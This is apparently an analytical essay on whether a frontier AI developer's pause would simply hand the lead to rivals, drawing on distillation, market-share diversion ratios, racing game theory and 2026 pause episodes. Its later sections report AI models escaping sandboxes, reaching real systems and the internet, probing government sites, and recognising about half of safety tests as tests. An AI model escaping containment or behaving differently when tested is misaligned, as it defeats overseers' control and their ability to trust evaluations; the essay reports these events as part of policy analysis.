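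If these figures hold up, Chinese developers are already losing much of what they would lose if American developers held back releases, and their lag should grow even without a pause. But the companies reported these figures themselves, and capability doesn't fall in proportion to data. Cutting 180 million messages by 99% leaves 1.8 million, more than twice the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment. One message may be less useful than one of those examples, and matching a frontier model takes far more data, so this comparison is only a reason to doubt that the gains would also fall by 99%.

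Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the new measures. Grey-market sellers in China resell access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some also offer their customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary.

Hiding a model's reasoning protects some skills from being copied better than others. When Claude works on a customer's software, it edits files and runs tests on the customer's machine, so the customer sees each action. A follower can record those actions, run tests to find out which code works, and continue with its own reinforcement learning. ChinaTalk thinks coding is where Chinese companies have gained most from following the leaders and are closest to the United States. But Gradient Flow thinks the American advantage in coding agents is large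 and doesn't appear to be shrinking. The disagreement matters because coding ability contributes directly to AI research and hacking.

### Independent innovation

The model would also fail if Chinese developers could do without American models, and there is some reason to think they could. More than half of the leading AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at NeurIPS, the field's main conference, though many of them work elsewhere. DeepSeek and others have produced important methods for running large models with less computing power. Beren argues that China has plenty of experts who could write training data, and that companies there distil mainly because it is cheaper and easier. If a pause ended distillation, they might turn to writing their own data.

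Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have come close only because of their talent, loopholes in export controls and distillation. It has a commercial interest in that view, since it wants tighter controls on its competitors. But some Chinese executives also worry about depending on distillation. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites one report that the ban was partly to avoid trouble with the White House. It also cites a Chinese outlet that paraphrased Zhang as saying that copying Claude could at best keep closing the gap, and that it would be "difficult to truly surpass" the original.

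If ByteDance's next models keep pace with those of Chinese companies that still distil, drafting is worth less than IFP thinks, and a pause in the United States would give the followers a chance to take the lead sooner. If they fall behind, that would support IFP's view, although ByteDance could also fall behind for other reasons.

### GLM-5.3 and Mythos

Cybersecurity provides the strongest evidence that followers can match a model its developer considered too dangerous to release widely. Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find security flaws in code and confirm that they are real. Anthropic had reported 83.8% for Mythos 5, whose release it restricted.

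Nobody had independently verified the CyberGym result, according to the report quoted in Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race*, which also points out that CyberGym is only one measure. On Epoch's broader cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 was five points below Mythos Preview, the earlier version, and 11 below the October leaders. Zhipu chose which result to publicise, so the index is the better guide to its general position.

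Still, a model doesn't have to lead overall to undo a release hold. If it can find and exploit flaws about as well as the withheld model, attackers can use it, and in GLM-5.3's case download it. The hold then gives defenders only the months before the competing model is released to fix flaws, and its value depends on how many they fix.

### The market below the frontier

A follower can gain customers without taking the frontier. In the six-month hold by every American developer, the follower's lag behind the frontier grows from 6.5 to 9.5 months, but its lag behind the best model on sale shrinks to 3.5 months. Customers who would have waited for the next American model would have more reason to use a Chinese one, especially for work that doesn't need the best model. Models that are free to download also suit companies that want to adapt them or run them on their own machines.

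Revenue figures suggest that popularity doesn't easily turn into money for training. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue rose from $200 million in April to about $300 million in June, according to NDTV, but Anthropic's annual rate a few months later was more than 200 times as high. When a developer gives its model away, other companies can run it and keep the income. ChinaTalk therefore doubts that all the revenue American companies lose in a pause would go to Chinese laboratories.

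Much of China's official effort targets this lower market anyway. Chan said in written testimony to a congressional committee that national programmes such as "AI Plus" are meant to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, education and government services. A company that sells cheap, adequate models to factories and hospitals can do well without leading the frontier.

A release hold could therefore leave users with weaker safeguards even if an American company still has the best model. Anthropic says Chinese developers have released near-frontier models without guardrails against misuse. If customers move to those models while they wait for the delayed release, the paused company's safeguards protect fewer people.

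## One successor, several, or a general slowdown

The leading AI developer has the most capable model, customers, and influence over how the rest of the industry manages risk. If it paused, these could go to different companies. Google might win the customers while OpenAI built the best model and another company gained the most influence over safety rules. The replaceability argument usually assumes that one rival would take over all three.

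According to Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in July 2026 to test frontier models across the industry, and other AI leaders endorsed the idea. Google had fallen behind by then, so this gives some support to Mowshowitz's view that a company can set an example without being first. But endorsing a proposal required little of the other leaders, and a rival changing how it tests or releases its models would be better evidence.

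### Where the customers would go

Customers are easier to count than influence. Economists who assess mergers use the diversion ratio, which is the share of a firm's lost customers that goes to one particular rival:

diversion ratio from A to B = customers who move from A to B ÷ all the customers A loses

Suppose a leader would have had 1,000 customers in June but has only 800 because it held back a new model. Of the 200 it lost, 90 went to company B, 60 went to company C, 20 switched to open-weight models and 30 stopped buying AI. The diversion ratios are 45% for B, 30% for C and 10% for open-weight models, and the other 15% left the market. The count excludes customers who would have switched anyway.

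When nobody has observed the switching, analysts often assume that departing customers divide among the rivals in proportion to market share:

diversion ratio from A to B = B's share ÷ (1 − A's share)

Which developer would gain most depends heavily on the market. Vercel, a software company, runs a gateway that connects developers' applications to many AI suppliers. In Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), Anthropic took 61% of spending in April, Google 21% and OpenAI 12%. If Anthropic's customers there moved their spending to rivals in proportion to current shares, Google would get 54% of it (21 ÷ 39) and OpenAI 31%. But among large companies that buy access to models directly, Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, puts Anthropic at 55% of spending and Google at 9%. Google would then get only 20% (9 ÷ 45).

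Later Vercel data provide a rough test of the proportional rule. Vercel reported that Anthropic still took 61% of spending in June, but its share had fallen to about 32% by the autumn, according to Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel*. OpenAI's share rose from 12% in April to about 15%. Anthropic lost 29 points while OpenAI gained about three, so most of the lost share went to other suppliers, and OpenAI received far less than the 31% of it that the rule predicts. This isn't a true diversion ratio, though, because total spending was also changing and Anthropic had not paused.

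Within a month of a model's peak use on the gateway, three in four of the teams that used it had moved to another model. Six in ten of the teams that switched chose a different laboratory, so about 45% of a model's users moved their main work away from its maker. That share is probably too high for the whole market, because people use a gateway partly to make switching easy. But four in five of the teams that switched moved to a newer model, and the leader would have none to offer during a release hold. Some teams that would normally have stayed with it would then have to go elsewhere.

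Other evidence suggests that customers are not very loyal to particular models. *The AI Colander* (Tunguz, 2026) finds that AI models keep from under 10% to about 40% of their customers after five months, while ordinary software companies keep roughly 90%. Many of the customers who leave a model move to the same company's next one. Around 70% of teams use three or more models, according to Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, so they can shift work between suppliers without signing a new contract. Metered billing makes this easier because customers can cut spending without cancelling anything. Metered use brought in about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

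New buyers' spending shifts fastest between developers. Among customers of Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, those buying AI tools for the first time split their spending 60/40 between OpenAI and Anthropic in early December 2025. By mid-March, Anthropic was getting more than 73% of first-time buyers' spending, according to Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026).

One company can gain customers without another losing them. In April, Anthropic passed OpenAI among Ramp's business customers, with 34.4% paying for Anthropic and 32.3% for OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). By October both shares had risen, to 44.8% for Anthropic and 40.6% for OpenAI, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). OpenAI's share in October was the same as a year earlier, while Anthropic's had nearly tripled.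 Many firms evidently added Claude without dropping ChatGPT. If Anthropic paused, some of them could use OpenAI more, and a count of paying firms would not show the change.

### Google's gain on OpenRouter

Some observers may see Google's recent gains on OpenRouter, another platform that offers developers hundreds of models, as a sign of who would gain Anthropic's customers if it paused. On Sunday 29 November, Google received 51.5% of what OpenRouter's users spent on the two companies' models, according to 中财网's *Gemini模型表现突出 谷歌AI支出反超Anthropic* (2026). Google's share had risen by more than 10 points in a week. A month earlier it had been about a quarter, according to Zonebourse's *Google bouscule la domination d'Anthropic dans l'IA* (2026).

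The rise followed Google's 18 November launch of Gemini 4 Neon, priced 25% below Claude Opus 5.5. OpenRouter's head of insights said developers came mainly for its performance on complex coding and less for its price.

These shares don't show how many customers left Anthropic. If nobody left Claude and its users kept spending $48.50 a day all month, Google's 25% share at the start would have been about $16 a day, and its share would have reached 51.5% if spending on Gemini roughly tripled. If total spending on the two companies instead stayed at $100 a day, Anthropic would have lost $26.50 of its $75, all of it to Google. The figures are equally consistent with a diversion ratio of zero and one of 100%.

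The day chosen, the Sunday after Thanksgiving, is a further problem. Businesses use AI much less at weekends. Among Ramp's customers, Sunday accounted for only 6.3% of the week's tokens (the pieces of text that models process and companies bill for), compared with about 14% if use were spread evenly. Individual developers probably make up a larger share of use on a Sunday than on a weekday.

A launch also attracts different people from those a pause drives away. Neon drew developers who wanted its strengths immediately. A hold by Anthropic would mostly affect customers waiting for its next model, and they might prefer OpenAI. The closest thing to a direct test was Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in the summer to comply with export controls. The ideal data would cover individual customers before, during and after that suspension, although OpenAI's delay of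 GPT-5.6 at around the same time would complicate the result.

Even if Google's gain on OpenRouter lasts, it may not lead to success with large companies. TickerTrends, a data firm, estimates that Antigravity, Google's coding product, earns $590 million a year, up almost 65% in four weeks. That is less than 1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue.

### Usage and money can go to different companies

Customers who leave for open-weight models take a lot of work away from the leader but bring their new suppliers little money. In June, open-weight models handled 29% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway for under 4% of the spending. Anthropic handled 32% of the tokens for 61% of the spending, so it earned about 14 times as much per token as the open-weight suppliers. If customers moved half of their Claude tokens to open-weight models at those average prices, the new suppliers would collect less than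 4% of what Anthropic had earned from all its tokens on the gateway.

Chinese developers' share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from 15% to 52% in the year to April 2026, according to CodeSOTA's *Agentic · Market trends* (2026). DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor* later put it at about two thirds. But Google and Anthropic did not lose volume during that year. Chinese models mostly attracted new work, perhaps work that nobody would have paid Claude's prices for.

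The right measure of who benefits from a pause depends on what worries people about it. Revenue shows which rival gets the money to train the next model, and the top American companies gain the most. Chinese developers matter much more when measured by token use, which better reflects how much work moves to models with weaker safeguards.

### Counting the successors

For capability, a forecaster gives each rival a probability pᵢ of holding the frontier after the pause, as in the weighted formula for care. The effective number of successors is one divided by the sum of the squared probabilities:

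N = 1 ÷ (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

If three rivals have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the squares add up to 0.46, so N is 1/0.46, or about 2.2. If one rival is certain to take over, N is 1. If four rivals are equally likely, N is 4. If one rival has a 90% chance and another 10%, N is about 1.2, because the unlikely one adds little.

N measures uncertainty about who comes first, not how many rivals arrive together. If Google were certain to come first, N would be 1 even if OpenAI were only a week behind. To predict how many rivals would catch up, the forecaster can also add up each one's estimated chance of reaching the paused leader's level before the pause ends. If those chances are 90%, 80% and 20%, the expected number is 1.9.

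If N is close to 1, the replaceability argument depends on a single company, and people can check its safety record, ask it for commitments and try to persuade it to pause too. How careful that company is determines whether the third premise holds. If N is high, a promise from one rival is not enough. If each rival independently has a 50% chance of matching the pause, the chance that all of them do is 50% with one rival, 25% with two and 12.5% with three.

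But rivals would probably not decide independently, because they respond to the same news, customers and governments. Each would also have less to gain from rushing if it expected to share the leader's customers with two others than if it expected to be the sole successor.

The value of persuading one more company to pause depends on which developer would lead next. If OpenAI and Anthropic are tied, as they were on Epoch's index in October, and every company that hasn't paused keeps its usual pace, the delay to the frontier would be roughly as follows.

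| Who stops training | Next in line | Longest delay to the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI | None |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Google | 2.5 months |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | xAI or Meta | 5–6 months |
| All five American developers | The best Chinese developers | 7–13 months, depending on how much they rely on copying |

One company's pause would gain nothing in this case, but it could achieve a great deal if it led the next two companies to pause as well. A calculation that assumes rivals never respond leaves this possibility out.

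### What rivals gain by racing

Rivals can respond to a pause by speeding up, carrying on or slowing down too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* presents the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both do better if they cooperated, but each has a reason to defect. The numbers below are hypothetical payoffs to one firm, where higher is better.

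| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm slows | 3 | 0 |
| Firm races | 4 | 1 |

Each firm gains one point by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1 point each. They would have got 3 each if neither had raced.

Two changes to the assumptions make cooperation possible. If the firm fears that its own racing could end in disaster, its payoff from racing alone might fall from 4 to 2. It then does best to slow if the rival slows and to race if the rival races, which game theorists call a stag hunt. Each firm mainly needs assurance that the other has slowed, which outside inspectors could provide. Inspections alone would not change the choice in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where a firm prefers to race even when it knows the rival has slowed.

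The firms may also face this choice repeatedly. Suppose each slows until the other races, then races in every later round. A firm that races first earns 4 instead of 3 in that round, but 1 instead of 3 in every round after it. If a firm values each round at a fraction d of the one before, it does at least as well by slowing when d is at least one third. Laboratories release models every few weeks, so a rival could quickly punish a broken promise. The calculation fails if one round decides the outcome, for instance because the winner gets an AI that improves itself faster than anyone can follow.

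*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models such a final race. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1, which is the chance of avoiding disaster if that team wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is how much it minds losing.

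Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader is ahead by Δ, and it chooses safety s. To overtake it, the runner-up must cut its own safety below s − Δ. Doing so gives it a payoff of nearly s − Δ, while staying behind gives it s(1 − e). Overtaking pays if s is greater than Δ ÷ e, so the leader can safely choose:

s = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

If e is 0.5 and the lead is 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2. With a lead of 0.3 it chooses 0.6, and with a lead of 0.5 or more it can be as safe as possible. A close race is therefore dangerous even if neither team is unusually reckless. After a pause, a single successor with a comfortable lead could be careful, while two evenly matched successors would push each other to cut corners.

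The paper also concludes that extra teams can raise the risk, and that risk rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. The second finding is a possible objection to joint pauses, which need companies to monitor one another, but the teams in the model can't make agreements, and monitoring a pause is meant to make an agreement credible. The model also leaves out customers, governments and the chance that a paused leader comes back, so it is better at explaining why narrow gaps matter than at predicting what any company would do.

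### How rivals behaved in 2026

On 28 July, employees of the leading laboratories published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. More than 1,200 people signed it, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

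The signatories wanted the option of a pause later, but did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had spoken to many of them and said "they don't want a pause". They also acknowledged that no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", which is the rivals' own version of the replaceability argument. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that pacing development as models become more capable was "in everyone's interest".

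This is good evidence that rivals might join a slowdown that applied to everyone. It is much weaker evidence that they would match one company's pause, which none of them promised to do. A company's scientists also do not decide when it releases models. Although Meta's chief scientist signed, Zuckerberg implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat. He also cited Meta's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Meta could therefore pause over a problem in its own model but not over one Anthropic found in Claude.

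Google's conduct in the autumn fits "carry on" better than either of the other responses. It released four Gemini 4 models in the seven weeks to 18 November, while its rivals were talking about slowing down. Google must have started work on those models well before November, when Anthropic's six-week training delay was due to begin, so the releases are unlikely to have been an attempt to exploit it. Google had also been behind in the summer, which gave it a reason to hurry whatever Anthropic did. Starting its next large training run earlier than planned would be stronger evidence that Google was exploiting the delay, but outsiders can't see that.

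Some large companies have shown little interest in taking over. The chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon have both said they are comfortable with others leading the frontier, although both companies still work on frontier models. Each is also a large investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so when a customer switches between the two, Microsoft and Amazon lose much less than the company the customer left. They therefore have less reason than most to object if one of the two pauses, but a pause by both would hurt them more.

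A company's reasons for holding back are hard to infer. Siegler lists cynical explanations for the summer's caution, such as that the laboratories could have wanted to keep out newcomers, control their spending before selling shares, or cope with a shortage of chips. He also thinks they may have been afraid of what they were seeing. A rival that slows because it is short of chips will speed up again when the chips arrive, so its pause is a poor guide to whether it would join a later one.

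### When a pause prompts the government to act

A leader can also slow its rivals by persuading a government to restrict all of them. In April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Axios credits the disclosure with pushing the Trump administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper. By the end of July, the administration had spent two months restricting frontier models. After Anthropic's models were suspended, the administration made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, because officials thought it had similar capabilities.

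OpenAI caught up in capability, as the second premise of the replaceability argument would predict. But it faced the same restriction as the leader before it, and could not immediately offer that capability to everyone.

Anthropic's release hold did not necessarily cause the government's restrictions. Officials may have reacted to what the model could do, and might have acted even sooner if Anthropic had released it. The restrictions covered access to finished models, so they did not stop rivals from training better ones. The administration applied them with few clear rules, which gave companies little basis for predicting what would happen next time. President Trump rejected calls for new rules in September.

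Even a small chance of government action matters if the leader's own lead is short. Suppose the leader pauses for P months and its closest rival is g months behind, with P longer than g. If q is the chance that the pause leads to a rule stopping every competitor that could otherwise take the lead for the same period, the expected delay is:

q × P + (1 − q) × g

If the leader pauses for six months with a one-month lead, a 20% chance of a rule that makes its rivals pause too raises the expected delay at the frontier from one month to two. If the leader and its rival are tied, the expected delay rises from zero to 1.2 months. An American rule wouldn't bind Chinese developers, but they are usually more than six months behind, so the pause would usually end before they caught up.

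The 20% is only an illustration, and supporters of a unilateral pause often disagree with critics mainly about q. Critics can also point out that if the government does nothing, the leader returns five months behind its rival and may have less influence the next time it asks for rules.

### Joint pauses and the cartel objection

Developers could agree in advance on when to pause together. Alaga and Schuett propose a five-step scheme for this in *Coordinated pausing*. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and if a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and similar models. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models. The developers then study the danger, add protections, and resume only when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

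During the pause, developers would also restrict access to similar models they had already released and stop publishing related research. The scheme therefore bars them from releasing frontier models with open weights, because access to those models could not be restricted later.

Alaga and Schuett consider four versions: a purely voluntary one that relies on public pressure, an agreement among developers, one in which a single auditor tests everyone's models, and a legal requirement. In all four, the discovery that stops the leader would also stop its likely successors. But the trigger is hard to define, and Alaga and Schuett don't say how dangerous a capability must be, or how similar a model must be for the pause to cover it. They also expect some developers to skip the tests, because testing takes time and they have an incentive to release models quickly. They suggest whistleblower programmes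 and outside investigators to catch this.

Competitors who agree to hold back products may break antitrust law, which forbids agreements that restrict competition. Based on proportional diversion ratios estimated from Vercel's April data, about 85% of the customers Anthropic lost by pausing alone would go to Google or OpenAI. If all three paused together, those customers would have little reason to switch between them, and only the other 15% or so would be likely to leave the group. Each company would therefore lose far less from a joint pause than from pausing alone, which makes a joint pause easier to arrange but is also what makes cartels attractive to their members.

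Critics of a slowdown also fear that it would strengthen the largest companies just as many others are trying to catch up, according to *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026). The effect would depend on the rule. If only the leaders pause, smaller companies can close the gap. A limit on the capability of all models would have a similar effect, since companies below the limit could keep advancing until they reached it. The critics' concern is more plausible if a rule freezes every company's computing power at its current level or requires licences that only large firms can afford. The leading companies would then keep their positions while saving money on training.

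An independent auditor could reduce the danger by telling developers only that a model had failed a test, so that they had no reason to discuss products or prices with one another. A legal requirement would go further, since companies would not need an agreement among themselves. Outsiders could also monitor prices. On Ramp, the average price of AI tokens recently fell by 21% while usage kept rising. If that decline stopped as soon as the leading companies paused together, and they offered no better explanation than the pause, regulators would have good reason to investigate.

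## What happened when leading developers held back in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each held something back in 2026, and these episodes are the closest thing to a direct test of the replaceability argument. They are a poor test because nobody can observe 2026 without the pauses, so each case requires an estimate of what would probably have happened otherwise.

| Episode | What stopped | How long | Public leader before | Public leader afterwards |
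|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos models | General release | Four months, February to June | OpenAI | OpenAI and Anthropic, almost tied |
| Claude Fable 5 | Customers' access | About 18 days in the summer | OpenAI and Anthropic, almost tied | Anthropic, narrowly |
| OpenAI in August | Some training, including its largest planned run | Two weeks or more | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| OpenAI in September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | OpenAI | OpenAI and Anthropic, tied |
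| GPT-6.1 Astra | General release | Until a newer model replaced it in November | Anthropic | Google, then Anthropic |
| Anthropic in November | The start of pretraining | At least six weeks, still running | Anthropic | Not yet known |

The first four rows use the ECI and the last two the Artificial Analysis index, which followed the November releases more closely.

### Mythos, February to June

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February, according to the post by Amodei that Constantin covered in October. Only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them until 9 June, when Anthropic opened a model of this class, Claude Fable 5, to all its customers after adding stronger safeguards against hacking. Anthropic kept training throughout and held back only the release.

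During those months OpenAI set the public records on the ECI, first with GPT-5.4 Pro and then with GPT-5.5 Pro, whose model families it released in March and April. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

Judging by the scores, the lead seems to have been shorter than that, at least in general ability. Epoch's ECI score for GPT-5.5 Pro was about two points higher than Anthropic's own score for Mythos Preview. If the two scores are comparable, OpenAI was selling a slightly better general model two to three months after Anthropic first had Mythos Preview. OpenAI must also have had GPT-5.5 Pro for a while before releasing it. If it finished the model a month before release, Anthropic's lead was only one or two months.

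The claim is more plausible for hacking, the ability that led Anthropic to hold the models back. In April, Mythos Preview was still three points ahead of GPT-5.5 on Epoch's cybersecurity index. By October, Anthropic said that the open-weight GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, about eight months after the first Mythos models existed.

If Anthropic had sold a Mythos model to everyone in February, it would probably have had the best public model for about two months before OpenAI overtook it. Holding Mythos back delayed public access to that level of general ability by about two months, because customers could buy something as good from April. It probably delayed public access to Mythos's level of hacking ability by the full four months, although an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it in April, according to Tech Trenches.

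There is also little evidence that the hold hurt Anthropic commercially. Anthropic overtook OpenAI among Ramp's business customers midway through the hold, and its share of spending on Vercel's gateway held steady from April to June. It might have grown faster with Mythos on sale, but it was short of computing capacity this year and might have struggled to serve a large new model to everyone in February.

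Mowshowitz is similarly cautious about Amodei's wider claim that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or parts of its lead for its mission. He thinks the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see.

### Fable 5's suspension

The second interruption was involuntary. Soon after the June launch, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for about 18 days to comply with export controls. The company still had the model, and its researchers could keep building the next one, so only customers lost access.

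The 18-day suspension could hardly have shown up in the rankings. The frontier on the ECI moves about 14 points a year, or 0.7 points in 18 days, while Epoch's margin of error for Fable 5 alone spans more than six points. OpenAI and Anthropic were already almost tied when the suspension began. The government's delay of GPT-5.6 also kept OpenAI, the most likely successor, from taking advantage. Fable 5 came back and was still first on the ECI at the start of September.

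There is no clear sign of a lasting commercial loss either. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% from the second quarter to the third, which Mowshowitz describes as disappointing by the company's own standards. He blames Fable's data retention rules, several Claude models that people disliked and the strength of OpenAI's Astra, and he mentions a possible seasonal dip. He doesn't list the suspension, and if it did drive customers away, that effect would be hard to separate from the others.

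### OpenAI's two pauses and a shelved model

On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI said it stopped one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

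Six days after that, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*, the model topped most leaderboards. Anthropic led the ECI when OpenAI announced the pause, but OpenAI had taken the lead about two weeks later.

Pausing may still do harm. OpenAI slowed down partly because Astra was extremely good at hacking. It got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%. A company is most likely to pause when it has just built something unusually strong, and it will then probably do well in the next ranking whether it pauses or not. Astra had presumably finished most of its training by August, so the pause would mainly have delayed later models.

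OpenAI's behaviour after the pause is also relevant to the third premise, about care. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), OpenAI released Astra even though outside testers had told the company that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, partly because it recognised about half of the tests as tests.

Anthropic, the obvious successor to OpenAI, also slowed part of its training that summer, for similar reasons. Its models had broken out of test environments and reached real computer systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported. Anthropic then suspended some of its cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments.

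In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. This was its second pause in development in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of the models on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

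Two rivals brought out strong models in those 11 days. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September. Both companies must have finished these models before OpenAI stopped, so neither release was a response to the pause. By 23 October Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the ECI, and they would probably have done so without the pause too.

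OpenAI used the pause to have teams of its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found routes to the live internet, which OpenAI closed. They also found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported.

In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests. This is the best candidate for a pause that changed which developer led.

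Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October and took first place on the Artificial Analysis index, which OpenAI and Anthropic had led for most of the year, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*. Carbon scored 59, one point more than Claude Opus 5.5 and two more than GPT-6 Astra, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

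OpenAI needed to gain more than two points to stay ahead of Carbon. It gained five between GPT-6 Astra and its next flagship release, GPT-6.2 Astra. If GPT-6.1 Astra had gained half as much, it would have scored about 59.5, level with Carbon. Nobody has published a score for GPT-6.1 Astra, so this is a guess, but Google quite possibly came first because OpenAI held that model back.

Google's lead was fragile in any case. The Czech news report *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě* (Hospodářské noviny) notes that Artificial Analysis had overhauled its index only a day before. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had tied on version 4.3 in September. On the new version, Astra was eight points ahead, even though neither model had changed. The overhaul could easily have produced Google's one-point lead too.

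Google also offered Carbon to cyber defenders first, and released it more widely only after Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it on 9 November. Google therefore led the index for 12 days, but it didn't lead at all among models on general sale.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and it took second place. The release came 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, which Engadget had suggested in September might be OpenAI's last major model for a while. GPT-6 Astra had come a little under two months after OpenAI's previous family. The second interval was two or three weeks longer, about the length of one of OpenAI's pauses, but two intervals are far too few to show that the pauses caused the difference.

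The index score understates OpenAI's progress in that time. Artificial Analysis's tests cost $4.00 a task on the new Astra and $6.24 on the old one, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matched the old Astra's score of 57 for $1.01 a task. A company that can't or won't release its strongest model can still compete by making a slightly weaker one much cheaper. OpenAI had also cut the price of its mid-tier model two days before Google announced Carbon, though PYMNTS presented that cut as an answer to Carbon.

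Opinions differ on who gained while OpenAI kept its best model inside the company. Google rose to first on a major index. But Mowshowitz, writing around the time of Anthropic's S-1 filing and before he could have assessed Carbon, thought Opus 5.5 was clearly the best offering and expected it to remain so until GPT-6.2 arrived. A month earlier, few people would have named Google. In mid-September, about six weeks before Google was first on the index, Alberto thought in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that other companies would find it hard to catch OpenAI and Anthropic.

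### Anthropic's delayed pretraining

The fourth case is the only one in which a developer delayed starting a new generation of models, and the delay was still in effect in early December. Anthropic first disclosed it on 26 October in the risk factors of its S-1, where it wrote that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new base model "for more than a month" to protect its model weights from theft. NDTV reported that Anthropic had paused training of its next flagship, but the company had not yet started the run.

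In his second essay on pacing, on 30 November, Amodei explained that the delay is meant to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. He writes that no safety or security incident prompted it (reprinted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

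According to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, the company has also shifted dozens of specialists to safety and security work in recent months and is transferring more than 100 others, and it says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Smaller-scale work continues during the delay, and Amodei expects it to recover part of the lost time, though far from all, according to a footnote to the essay.

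This delay should not show in the rankings yet. If, for illustration, pretraining takes three months and later training and testing take three more, a run started in mid-November would produce a model in mid-May, and one started in early January would produce it in early July. Until mid-May the public rankings would be the same with or without the delay, because everything Anthropic released before then would come from older runs, as Fable 5.2 did.

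The effect may be hard to see even in 2027. At the usual 14 points a year, the ECI rises about 1.6 points in six weeks. The research organisation METR, which examined Anthropic from the inside this autumn, estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the ECI sped up as much, it would rise about 3.2 points in six weeks, still half the width of Epoch's margin of error for Fable 5.

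Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial", and it is large relative to Anthropic's lead. Based on the November index scores, Anthropic led OpenAI by zero to six weeks, depending on the effort setting, so the delay could erase the whole lead. That assumes OpenAI and Google start their next runs on time, and outsiders don't know when those are due.

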